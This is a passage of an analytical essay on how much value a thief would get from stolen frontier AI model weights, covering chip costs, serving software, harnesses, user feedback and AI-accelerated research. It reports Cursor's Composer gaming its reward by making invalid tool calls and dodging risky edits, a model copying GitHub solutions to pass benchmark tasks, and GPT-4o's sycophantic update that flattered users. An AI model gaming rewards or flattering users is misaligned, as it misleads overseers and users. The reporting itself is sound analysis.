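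Renting chips works well for small jobs. At the H200 rents that SemiAnalysis lists, sixteen chips cost between $20 and $33 an hour. At the measured rate of 1.4 coding agents per chip, a million agents would need 714,000 H200s, about twice the number of H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Renting them would cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million an hour, and no cloud company could supply that many without noticing. The need for computing power is therefore a weak obstacle to someone planning a few attacks but a strong one to someone who wants a huge number of agents.

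### Competing with the owner on price

Batching, or processing several users' requests together, supports Banerjee's argument that a thief would lack the scale to undercut the owner's price. As long as speed is limited mainly by reading the weights from memory, doubling the number of users served in each batch roughly halves the cost per token. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut costs by a factor of 2.6. A thief secretly serving a few customers would often run its chips well below capacity, which would raise its cost per token.

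Older chips would put a thief at a further disadvantage. Based on the AgentPerf figures, running one coding agent on an H200 costs roughly $0.90 to $1.50 an hour in rent. Even if a GB300 cost five times as much to rent as an H200, each agent on it would cost about an eighth as much.

The argument is weaker against a thief that already runs a large cloud service. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that engineers outside DeepSeek served its published model at 22,300 output tokens a second on eight H100s. DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives 14,800 for eight H800s in its own service. The outsiders ran a test with 2,000-token inputs while DeepSeek handled real traffic, so this doesn't prove that they were more efficient. But they clearly didn't need DeepSeek's own serving software to get good results.

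An owner's prices may also be far above its running costs. DeepSeek calculated a theoretical profit of 545 per cent over the cost of its chips, before research and training costs. A cloud company with stolen weights would have no training to pay for and could charge much less than the usual price. The owner could match that price, but would then lose much of the income it needed to develop the next model. So Banerjee may be right that the owner would keep its customers, even if the theft seriously damaged its profits. Fear of lawsuits would probably deter most established cloud companies from selling access to a stolen model.

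Banerjee acknowledges that corporate bureaucracy might delay the owner's response to the theft of an unreleased model, and that the thief could profit in the meantime. The thief could instead sell the file to another state for perhaps $100 million or more. Banerjee doubts it would be worth that much if open models are only a few months behind.

A state with a large fleet of its own chips does not need to sell anything. At the AgentPerf rate, it could run about 28,000 coding agents on 20,000 H200s, or more than a million on 20,000 GB300s. The type of chip therefore matters as much as the number, which is one reason American export rules target the most powerful ones. If each agent needed a hundred times more inference, as in Ord's scenario, the GB300s could run only about 11,500 agents. That is still a large staff for a cyberattack unit or a research laboratory, but far fewer than the millions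 of copies that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects a developer to be able to run on the chips it used for training.

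## Controlled tests of the same weights in different harnesses and on different hosts

Someone with copied weights and enough chips to run them can still get worse results than the owner does, because they also have to set up the serving software and choose a harness. Testers can measure this loss directly by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the host or the harness, since many companies host the same open-weight models and most models will run in several harnesses.

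### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes its weights and also sells access to the models. After it released Kimi K2 in 2025, users reported problems with tool calls, a model's requests for its harness to run a tool. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a public test that sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is how often the two agree on when to call a tool:

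F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. Outputs vary by chance, so even Moonshot's own service averaged 84 per cent when the company tested it repeatedly on K2-0905. Moonshot accepts scores above 80 per cent. The other measure is the share of tool calls that follow the format the tool requires.

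In November 2025, every tool call from Moonshot's own K2-0905 service had a valid format. Five of 14 outside set-ups also scored 100 per cent, but six scored only 72 to 76 per cent. Groq's calls were all valid, but it often called tools when Moonshot's service did not, or failed to call them when it did, which gave it an F1 score of only 70 per cent. For the newer K2 Thinking model, the share of valid calls ranged from 83 to 100 per cent.

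Such errors add up when a model works as an agent. If each call has a 72 per cent chance of being valid and the errors are independent, an agent will make ten valid calls in a row only about 4 per cent of the time (0.72¹⁰). A good harness can return an error message and let the model try again, which limits the damage but uses more time and tokens.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains where many of the errors came from. vLLM is a free serving program that many hosts use. When an engineer first ran Kimi K2 on it, he got 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from Moonshot's service. He found three faults, two of which involved the chat template, a small program that comes with the weights and turns a conversation into the exact text the model expects.

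First, vLLM silently dropped one of the template's settings. The prompt then ended after the user's message, without the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model often continued the text instead of calling a tool. Second, vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. Third, the parser, which picks tool calls out of the model's output, expected names such as "functions.search:2" and discarded calls to "search:2".

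Moonshot's staff helped find the causes and corrected the templates. Valid calls rose to about 1,000, and the F1 score reached 84 per cent, the same as Moonshot's average. About a quarter of the calls were still invalid because the model sometimes called tools that were not available for that request. Moonshot's service uses an "Enforcer" that stops the model from producing the name of an unavailable tool. The Enforcer is not in the weights file, but the technique is public and Moonshot advises other hosts to use it.

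Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company later traced many odd benchmark scores to hosts and users choosing the wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks each token. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models and works with the developers of serving software to fix faults. Someone who stole the weights could still use the public test, which Moonshot ran in full in about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Renting sixteen H200s for that long would cost roughly $300 to $500.

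### gpt-oss and other models

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Within days, Artificial Analysis had tested the model on 11 hosts, using the 30 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition for American school students. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the results. Six hosts each had a median score of 28 correct answers (93.3 per cent). Microsoft's Azure got 24, and CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of open models, got 11.

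Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort even if the customer had asked for high. Microsoft fixed this within days, and by 20 August Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3 per cent. Amazon's score was still 80 per cent on that date, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* later found that the reasoning setting had no effect when requests reached Amazon through OpenRouter.

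Artificial Analysis now publishes a broader comparison, described in its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. It runs each model itself, using the developer's recommended settings, and treats the result as the reference. It then tests every host on tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents, divides each host's score by the reference score, and averages the three ratios.

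The hosts of gpt-oss-120b still differed in late 2026, more than a year after the model's release. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts ten of 15 hosts at or above 97 per cent of the reference. Amazon had risen to 104 per cent. Together AI, which had been among the best on the mathematics questions, was at 81 per cent, and Google was lowest at 78 per cent.

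The same weights score differently across hosts for several reasons. On the tool-calling test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent while the reference scored 37, because hosts format and read tool calls differently. With GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, the main cause was a limit on the length of answers. The strictest hosts cut the model off before it had finished reasoning and scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. Some hosts also lose accuracy by storing the weights in fewer bytes per number. Epoch AI also saw empty responses, timeouts and refused requests, and found that hosts served new models noticeably worse than established ones.

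Google presumably has engineers who could run gpt-oss-120b as well as anyone, so a low score doesn't prove that a host lacks the skill. Hosts often accept some loss of accuracy for speed or lower costs. A state running a stolen model for its own use could choose differently.

Comparing the reference copies with the developers' own services is a better guide to what skilled outsiders can achieve. Artificial Analysis runs its copies on vLLM or SGLang, another free serving program. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own service scored only slightly above the reference, and most other hosts were statistically level with it. In Artificial Analysis' Kimi K3 comparison, Moonshot's service scored 100 per cent of the reference, and nine services from other companies scored between 93 and 102 per cent. Any private serving software DeepSeek and Moonshot have doesn't seem to make their models more accurate.

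Those two companies want others to run their models well, and publish instructions for doing so. A thief might have to run a stolen model without instructions, particularly if its design is unusual. Even for Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta has published, Artificial Analysis needed a special version of SGLang with a corrected tool-call parser.

### One model in several harnesses

Harnesses can make a larger difference than hosts, but results vary widely. The lowest and highest scores below come from the same model in different harnesses.

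| Benchmark | Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 96.0% (Pi) | 97.7% (OpenCode) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 84.1% (Pi) | 91.6% (OpenCode) |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% (Goose) | 50% (OpenCode and OpenHands) |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | MiniMax M2.5 | 38% (Goose) | 46% (OpenCode and OpenHands) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) |
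| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.1% (OpenCode) | 100% (CORE-Agent) |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (CORE-Agent) | 94.9% (Codex) |

The most carefully controlled tests show the smallest differences. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks from real projects. The simplest harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored almost the same in all three. The choice of harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, and the choice of model explained 2.7 per cent.

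Both percentages are low partly because these models solve nearly every task, which leaves little room for results to differ. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used 50 command-line tasks that were hard enough to avoid this problem. Changing the harness moved the success rate by at most 8 percentage points, and changing the model moved it by 4 to 10. With so few tasks, most of these differences could be due to chance. The harnesses differed far more in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses may count tokens differently.

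The Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores come from a public leaderboard where teams submit their own harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) analysed 20 models that appeared with at least three harnesses each. The median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points, and the gap was at least 10 points for 14 of the 20 models. Teams chose their own prompts and settings, so these comparisons are not controlled. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow as more teams take part, so it is a poor estimate of the difference between two well-made harnesses picked at random.

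CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, shows how much the match between model and harness can matter. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that CORE-Agent was the best harness for Claude Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. The benchmark has only 39 tasks, but the 44-point gap between harnesses for GPT-5.4 is too large to put down to chance. CORE-Agent and OpenCode, the two harnesses with the most failures, also failed in different ways. More than half of CORE-Agent's 26 failures involved the wrong measure or calculation, while OpenCode more often ran out of time trying to fix something or could not install the software it needed.

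A single popular harness is therefore a poor test of what copied weights can do. Someone who tried GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would think it was a mediocre model.

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

METR, an American research organisation, measures how long a task AI agents can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a curve to each agent's results. The curve has the form

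p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR normally uses its own harnesses, and some readers suspected that this made models look weaker than they were. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and takes the one it rates highest.

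METR then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR thought Claude Code might need more tokens than the tests allowed, but quadrupling the limit barely changed the result. The comparison could still be unfair to the companies' products, because people mostly use them interactively and METR's tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, when nobody could reply. METR also tested the ordinary GPT-5 rather than the version trained for Codex, though it doubted that version would have doubled the time horizon.

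### Better harnesses and newer models

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to put a value on improvements of this kind in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They looked at tools, prompting methods, harnesses and other enhancements that developers add after the main training. For each one they estimated a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor k by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement:

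performance of the plain model trained with kC = performance of the enhanced model trained with C.

Most of the enhancements had a k above 5, and some exceeded 20, while any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. These estimates came from older models and various published benchmarks. Developers have since built some of the methods into training. Early models, for example, reasoned step by step only when prompted to, but today's reasoning models do so without being prompted, so someone who copies their weights gets that improvement too.

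More recent studies give the gain from a harness in benchmark points, which makes it easy to compare with the gain from a newer model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists several OpenAI models in the same two harnesses:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 82.2% |

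GPT-5.3-Codex in Terminus 2 scored less than 2 points higher than the older GPT-5.2 in Codex. An unsuitable harness can therefore lower a score by about as much as going back one model version, or a few months of progress. But a good harness doesn't make up for being several versions behind. GPT-5's best result in any harness was 49.6 per cent, more than 30 points below GPT-5.5 in Codex.

An earlier version of CORE-Bench gave a similar result. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1 per cent in the CORE-Agent harness but 35.6 per cent in a general-purpose one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six months earlier, matched that lower score in CORE-Agent.

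The advantage of an elaborate harness may be shrinking. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 programming tasks, GPT-4o scored between 23 and 39 per cent depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent in mini-swe-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, and 77.6 per cent in the much larger OpenHands. Newer models probably need less guidance, but they may also have seen the problems or their solutions in training, which would make the harness matter less. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that such contamination is growing.

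### How much of the harness is secret

A thief could use the public Codex harness and might also have Claude Code's leaked source to study. Judging by the published scores, a thief with neither would often have done nearly as well using another open harness. Anthropic's best reported score for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent, about 3 points above the score with OpenHands. Google's score for Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points above the score with an open harness.

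On other tests, the developers' harnesses did better than outsiders' in some cases and worse in others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 55.4 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro in Claude Code and 45.9 per cent in a standardised harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 did worse in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, the benchmark's basic harness, where it scored 62.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did far better in TongAgents than in Google's Gemini CLI. Outsiders can evidently write harnesses at least as good as the developers' for some tasks.

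Most of the parts that stay secret are on the developers' servers. For example, Moonshot's service corrects the names of earlier tool calls before they reach the model, a step that the vLLM engineer did not know he needed. Small corrections like this are easy to reproduce once someone knows about them, but an outsider may first have to work out why the model is performing badly.

### What a careful or careless holder loses

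A competent team with a complete copy of the weights, the chat template and the recommended settings should be able to serve a model at close to its full accuracy. Most measured hosts of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 are within 3 per cent of the reference. In most of the comparisons above, a team using a good open harness would lose no more than a few points, and it might do better than the owner. It would need to try more than one harness, because the best one for one model can be the worst for another.

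A careless holder of the weights could lose far more performance. In its first run on vLLM, Kimi K2 made about a sixth as many valid tool calls as it did on Moonshot's service, and GPT-5.4 lost almost half its CORE-Bench score in the wrong harness. Such losses are large enough to make a frontier model useless as an agent, or at least worse than a well-run open model.

Even so, the losses are usually temporary if the holder knows what to look for. If the owner sells access to the same model, a thief can send both copies the same questions and compare the answers, as Moonshot does to check its hosts. A thief with an unreleased model has no working copy for comparison and might mistake a broken template for a weak model. Stealing the serving configuration along with the weights would avoid much of this trouble.

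### Longer projects

These tests probably understate what a harness contributes to long projects. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and Vats and Golev only 15. METR's tasks can take much longer, but they are self-contained enough for a freelancer who has never seen the project to attempt. The forum critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* says METR has too few long tasks. A commenter who appears to work at METR agreed, and accepted that Opus 4.6's time horizon was already too long to measure accurately.

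Automatic grading can also pass code that is too untidy for a project to accept. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* includes a newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, that grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Agents can cheat as well. When Dan and colleagues left internet access open, one frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes held up once GitHub was blocked. A harness that allows web searches could therefore raise a model's score without making the model better at programming.

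Accuracy scores also leave out reliability. DeepInfra reached 98 per cent of the reference accuracy on gpt-oss-120b, but almost a third of requests to it failed in Artificial Analysis's speed tests. Someone asking a single question can try again, but an agent that makes hundreds of requests over several days needs a harness that can recover from failures, save its progress and keep track of what it has already done. A 50-minute test barely measures these abilities, so a harness that would lose track of a project on the third day could still get a perfect score.

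## Evidence on evaluation, telemetry and user feedback over time

A developer whose customers leave agents running for days can learn from its records where those agents lose track of the task. Someone with only a copy of the weights sees only the failures that occur in their own use. The copy starts out as good as the original, so the owner's records and tests matter only if they let the owner improve faster afterwards. Azoulay and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether user data would have this effect in AI. Economists have measured the effect in web search, where companies have been learning from users' clicks for much longer.

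### What search engines learn from clicks

If many people who search for the same thing skip the first result and click the third, a search engine can move the third one up. Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's searches, so it collects far more of this data than anyone else. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used the internal logs of Google's main American rival, Microsoft's Bing, to estimate how much the data improves search results. They followed 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of in the previous year for another year as searches built up. They measured the quality of results by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

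Interest in a news story fades, so people who search for it late may click less often however good the results are. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes in click-through rate that they could trace to a change in the top result. They fitted this curve:

r = a + β(n^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

Here r is the click-through rate, n is the number of earlier searches for the same term, and a is a constant. They estimated β at 0.0056 and θ at 0.946. When θ is this close to 1, the curve is almost logarithmic, so each doubling of n adds roughly the same amount to r. Going from one earlier search to two raises the rate by about 0.4 percentage points, and going from 2,500 to 5,000 raises it by about 0.6 points, so each additional search adds less as n grows. On these estimates, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

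Better results also do little to win users. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants to try Bing and, for part of that group, used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's results. Bing's share in that part of the group fell by 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Experience with the product had a larger effect. A third of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks kept it when they were free to choose again. Allcott and colleagues also combined the experiment with their curve to simulate giving Bing all of Google's click data, and Google's simulated share of American desktop searches stayed at 88.9 per cent.

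They call the simulation speculative. New search terms rarely become very popular, so the curve has to extend beyond most of the data, and the experiment can't rule out a fall of up to 9 points from reversing the results. But sharing data had only a minor effect even when they assumed the strongest response to quality that their results allow.

### Why rare queries matter

A small search engine might gain more from extra data than Bing, which already has a lot. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) tested one with Cliqz, a small company in Munich. Cliqz kept its algorithm and its index of web pages fixed and changed only how much data on past searches the algorithm could use. People who did not know where the results came from then rated them.

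More data substantially improved the results for rare queries but hardly improved those for popular queries, for which Cliqz was already about as good as Google. Cliqz's results were much worse for rare queries than for popular ones, while Google's were only slightly worse. Rare queries made up 74 per cent of the traffic in the study. Allcott and colleagues defined rare queries differently, as those with fewer than 100 searches a year, and found that they made up 38.7 per cent of searches on Bing.

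The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If every doubling of data adds about half a percentage point, Bing, with roughly a ninth of the combined data, is about three doublings behind and could gain around 1.5 points. A company with a thousandth of the data is ten doublings behind and could gain around 5 points. Klein and colleagues conclude that making large search engines share data is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient, which fits both sets of results.

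A follower can also lose data it relies on. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a smaller Chinese search engine that used the market leader's suggestions to help complete its users' queries. When they removed that access for some users, clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6 per cent, according to Klein and colleagues. The company lost some quality but still had a working product.

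American courts have taken up the question too. In 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The Department of Justice asked for several remedies, including the sale of Google's Chrome browser and, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, ten years of data sharing with rivals. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta let Google keep Chrome but ordered it to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, a practice Mehta allowed. Google wants the whole verdict overturned. The two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.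 Nobody will be able to compare the simulated effect of data sharing with a real one for some time.

### From clicks to model weights

Stolen weights already contain the effect of all the feedback that the owner used in training, so the thief misses only what the owner learns after the theft. By contrast, someone who copies a search engine's algorithm gets none of its click data.

If feedback on AI models had the same logarithmic returns as clicks, that loss would be small at first. An owner that had collected feedback at a steady rate for two years would go from 24 months' worth to 33 in another nine months, which is less than half a doubling. The owner would gain much more from new kinds of use, such as a programming language that few customers had tried before. These are like rare queries, and a thief with few users would seldom see them.

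The comparison with search is limited because training a model on one kind of task can improve it on others, whereas a click on one search result provides little information about other searches. This could make feedback more valuable than it is in search, but it could also mean that a thief needs much less of it.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, the American maker of a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has published figures on the value of live feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good outputs.

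Cursor's editor records how users react to what the model does, such as whether they keep an edit or send an annoyed follow-up. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns the reactions into rewards, and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs its private tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

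This training improved Composer 1.5 in a comparison between groups of users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. Jackson and colleagues don't report the size of the groups or the number of training rounds that produced the gains. These gains are useful for a company with many customers, but they're much smaller than the usual difference between model generations.

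Speed also matters because the method works best when the model being trained is the one that produced the data. Feedback on an older version partly concerns mistakes that the new one no longer makes. Stolen usage records would therefore become less useful each time the stolen weights were trained further.

The model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. A newcomer would have to find and fix similar problems.

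Cursor also shows what a company can do with someone else's weights. It built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored higher on a coding index than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did at their lower reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Cursor credits the improvement over Composer 2 to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. So a company that starts with a good model's weights can improve the model a great deal, but Cursor already had a harness, engineers, chips and customers, and a thief in hiding would have trouble getting customers.

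### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

More feedback can make a model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

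The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had three chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version also liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' reactions and released the update. Within two days, it could see from usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

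OpenAI had more users to learn from than any other AI company, and those users' approval led it to release a worse, more sycophantic model. Having so many users then helped it notice the mistake quickly. Anyone who had stolen that week's weights would have had the sycophantic model without the warning from users, though this might not have mattered to a criminal who wanted the model for hacking.

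OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the figures look good. The expert testers' doubts turned out to be better evidence than the trial with users, and they drew on tacit judgement that isn't in the weights.

### What private tests add and what simulation can replace

Developers use private tests to check whether a change is an improvement. Without such tests, a team that trains copied weights further could easily make the model worse without noticing. Public benchmarks help, but their answers may be in a model's training data, and some qualities have no good benchmark. For example, Cursor worked on how Composer 2.5 communicates and how much effort it puts into each task. Cursor considers both important to users and poorly measured by existing tests.

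Such a test doesn't have to be large. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for programmers, users liked the speed of Cursor's early Composer prototype but did not find it capable enough for daily work. Cursor then made an internal benchmark from its own code and development work, aiming for a version that its own developers would choose to use every day. Any competent software company could make a similar benchmark from its own code. A team with copied weights would lose some time without the owner's tests, but it could write substitutes for the tasks it cares about.

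Developers can also replace much of the feedback from users with training examples written by models and with simulated environments in which software grades the results. For example, software can run tests on a program to check whether it works, without a user having to rate it. AlphaGo Zero needed no records of human games because the rules of Go determine who has won.

Jackson and colleagues point out that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately but has much more trouble simulating the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes their mind and has opinions about style. Using models to play the user helps somewhat but introduces new errors.

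User feedback therefore gives owners the largest advantage in products judged by customer satisfaction, such as a general chatbot or a writing assistant, and the smallest in tasks that software can grade. Many of the tasks that worry security experts can be graded this way. For example, software can check whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded, so an army without any customers could use its own test networks to train a stolen model to hack.

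### How a stolen copy ages

Even if the holder never improves it, a copy stays useful until something equally good is free. Suppose that open-weight models trail the best released models by L months, and that a thief steals a model U months before its owner would have released it. The owner releases the model after U months, and a free model matches it L months later. The thief's lead over anyone who simply waits for a free download is therefore about

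L + U months.

With L = 6 and U = 3, the lead is nine months. If the model had already been on sale for two months, U would be −2 and the lead would be four months. Any time spent getting the copy to work shortens the lead by the same amount.

The thief's lead also depends on the opponent. Once the owner releases the model, a company's security team can buy access to it and use it to find and fix the flaws the thief is looking for, so the thief's lead over that team lasts only U months, or three in this example. The lead lasts the full nine months over a rival that can use only free models.

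This calculation assumes that everyone keeps improving at the old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives reason to doubt that. METR's team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 of its staff, and estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

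This estimate rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one wouldn't surprise it. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore fairly good, but "twice" is only a rough central estimate.

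In the example, free models start 6 units of capability behind the best released model, where one unit is a month of progress at the old pace. If the owner's pace doubles to 2 units a month, a model three months from release is 6 units ahead of the best released model and 12 units ahead of the free ones.

| Pace after the theft | Time until a free model matches the copy | Owner's lead over the copy by then |
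|---|---|---|
| Owner and free models at the old pace | 9 months | 9 units |
| Both twice as fast | 6 months | 12 units |
| Only the owner twice as fast | 12 months | 24 units |

If everyone speeds up, the stolen copy loses its advantage sooner. If only the owner speeds up, the copy stays ahead of free models for longer but falls much further behind the owner. METR's estimate isn't enough to tell which case applies, because it covers one company and provides little evidence of how fast open-weight developers are improving. In all three rows, a thief who wants to stay near the frontier has to steal again or learn to improve the model, as East Germany needed a steady supply of new information.

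### What Anthropic kept out of the report

METR's report also bears on the value of what isn't in the weights. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described this evidence as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists what METR could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

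A stolen weights file would contain none of this. Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could use it to improve their models faster, but that is only weak evidence of its value, since a company loses little by hiding too much. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a rival could not reproduce the acceleration just by buying chips at a faster rate.

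### A stolen model as an AI researcher

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This also supports an argument against relying on the owner's ability to stay ahead. If models now help to improve models, a thief who steals one also gains some of the means of improvement, because the stolen model could write training code, build the missing tests and generate practice tasks.

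Banerjee gives the example of a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. If a lagging country stole the model before release and used it in its own laboratories, it could overtake the leader far more easily. If it had the model nine months before free models caught up, it could do 45 months' worth of its ordinary research in that time, a gain of three years.

METR's figures suggest a much smaller gain from the models that Anthropic has now. If AI supplied four fifths of the extra speed, it raised Anthropic's pace of improvement from 1.2 to 2 times the old pace, a factor of about 1.7. Nine months at that rate are worth about 15 months of research without AI, a gain of six months. Both the doubling and AI's share of it are uncertain. METR had no decisive evidence on how much AI contributed, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some of them put the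 speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

The multiplier also applies to Anthropic as a whole, whose researchers use the models together with its code, tests, chips and experience. A thief may have much less of each. According to a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, even instant coding can at most double a project's output if half of the project's time goes on other work that nothing speeds up. Running experiments on scarce chips could be such a bottleneck for a thief. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, at least at Anthropic.

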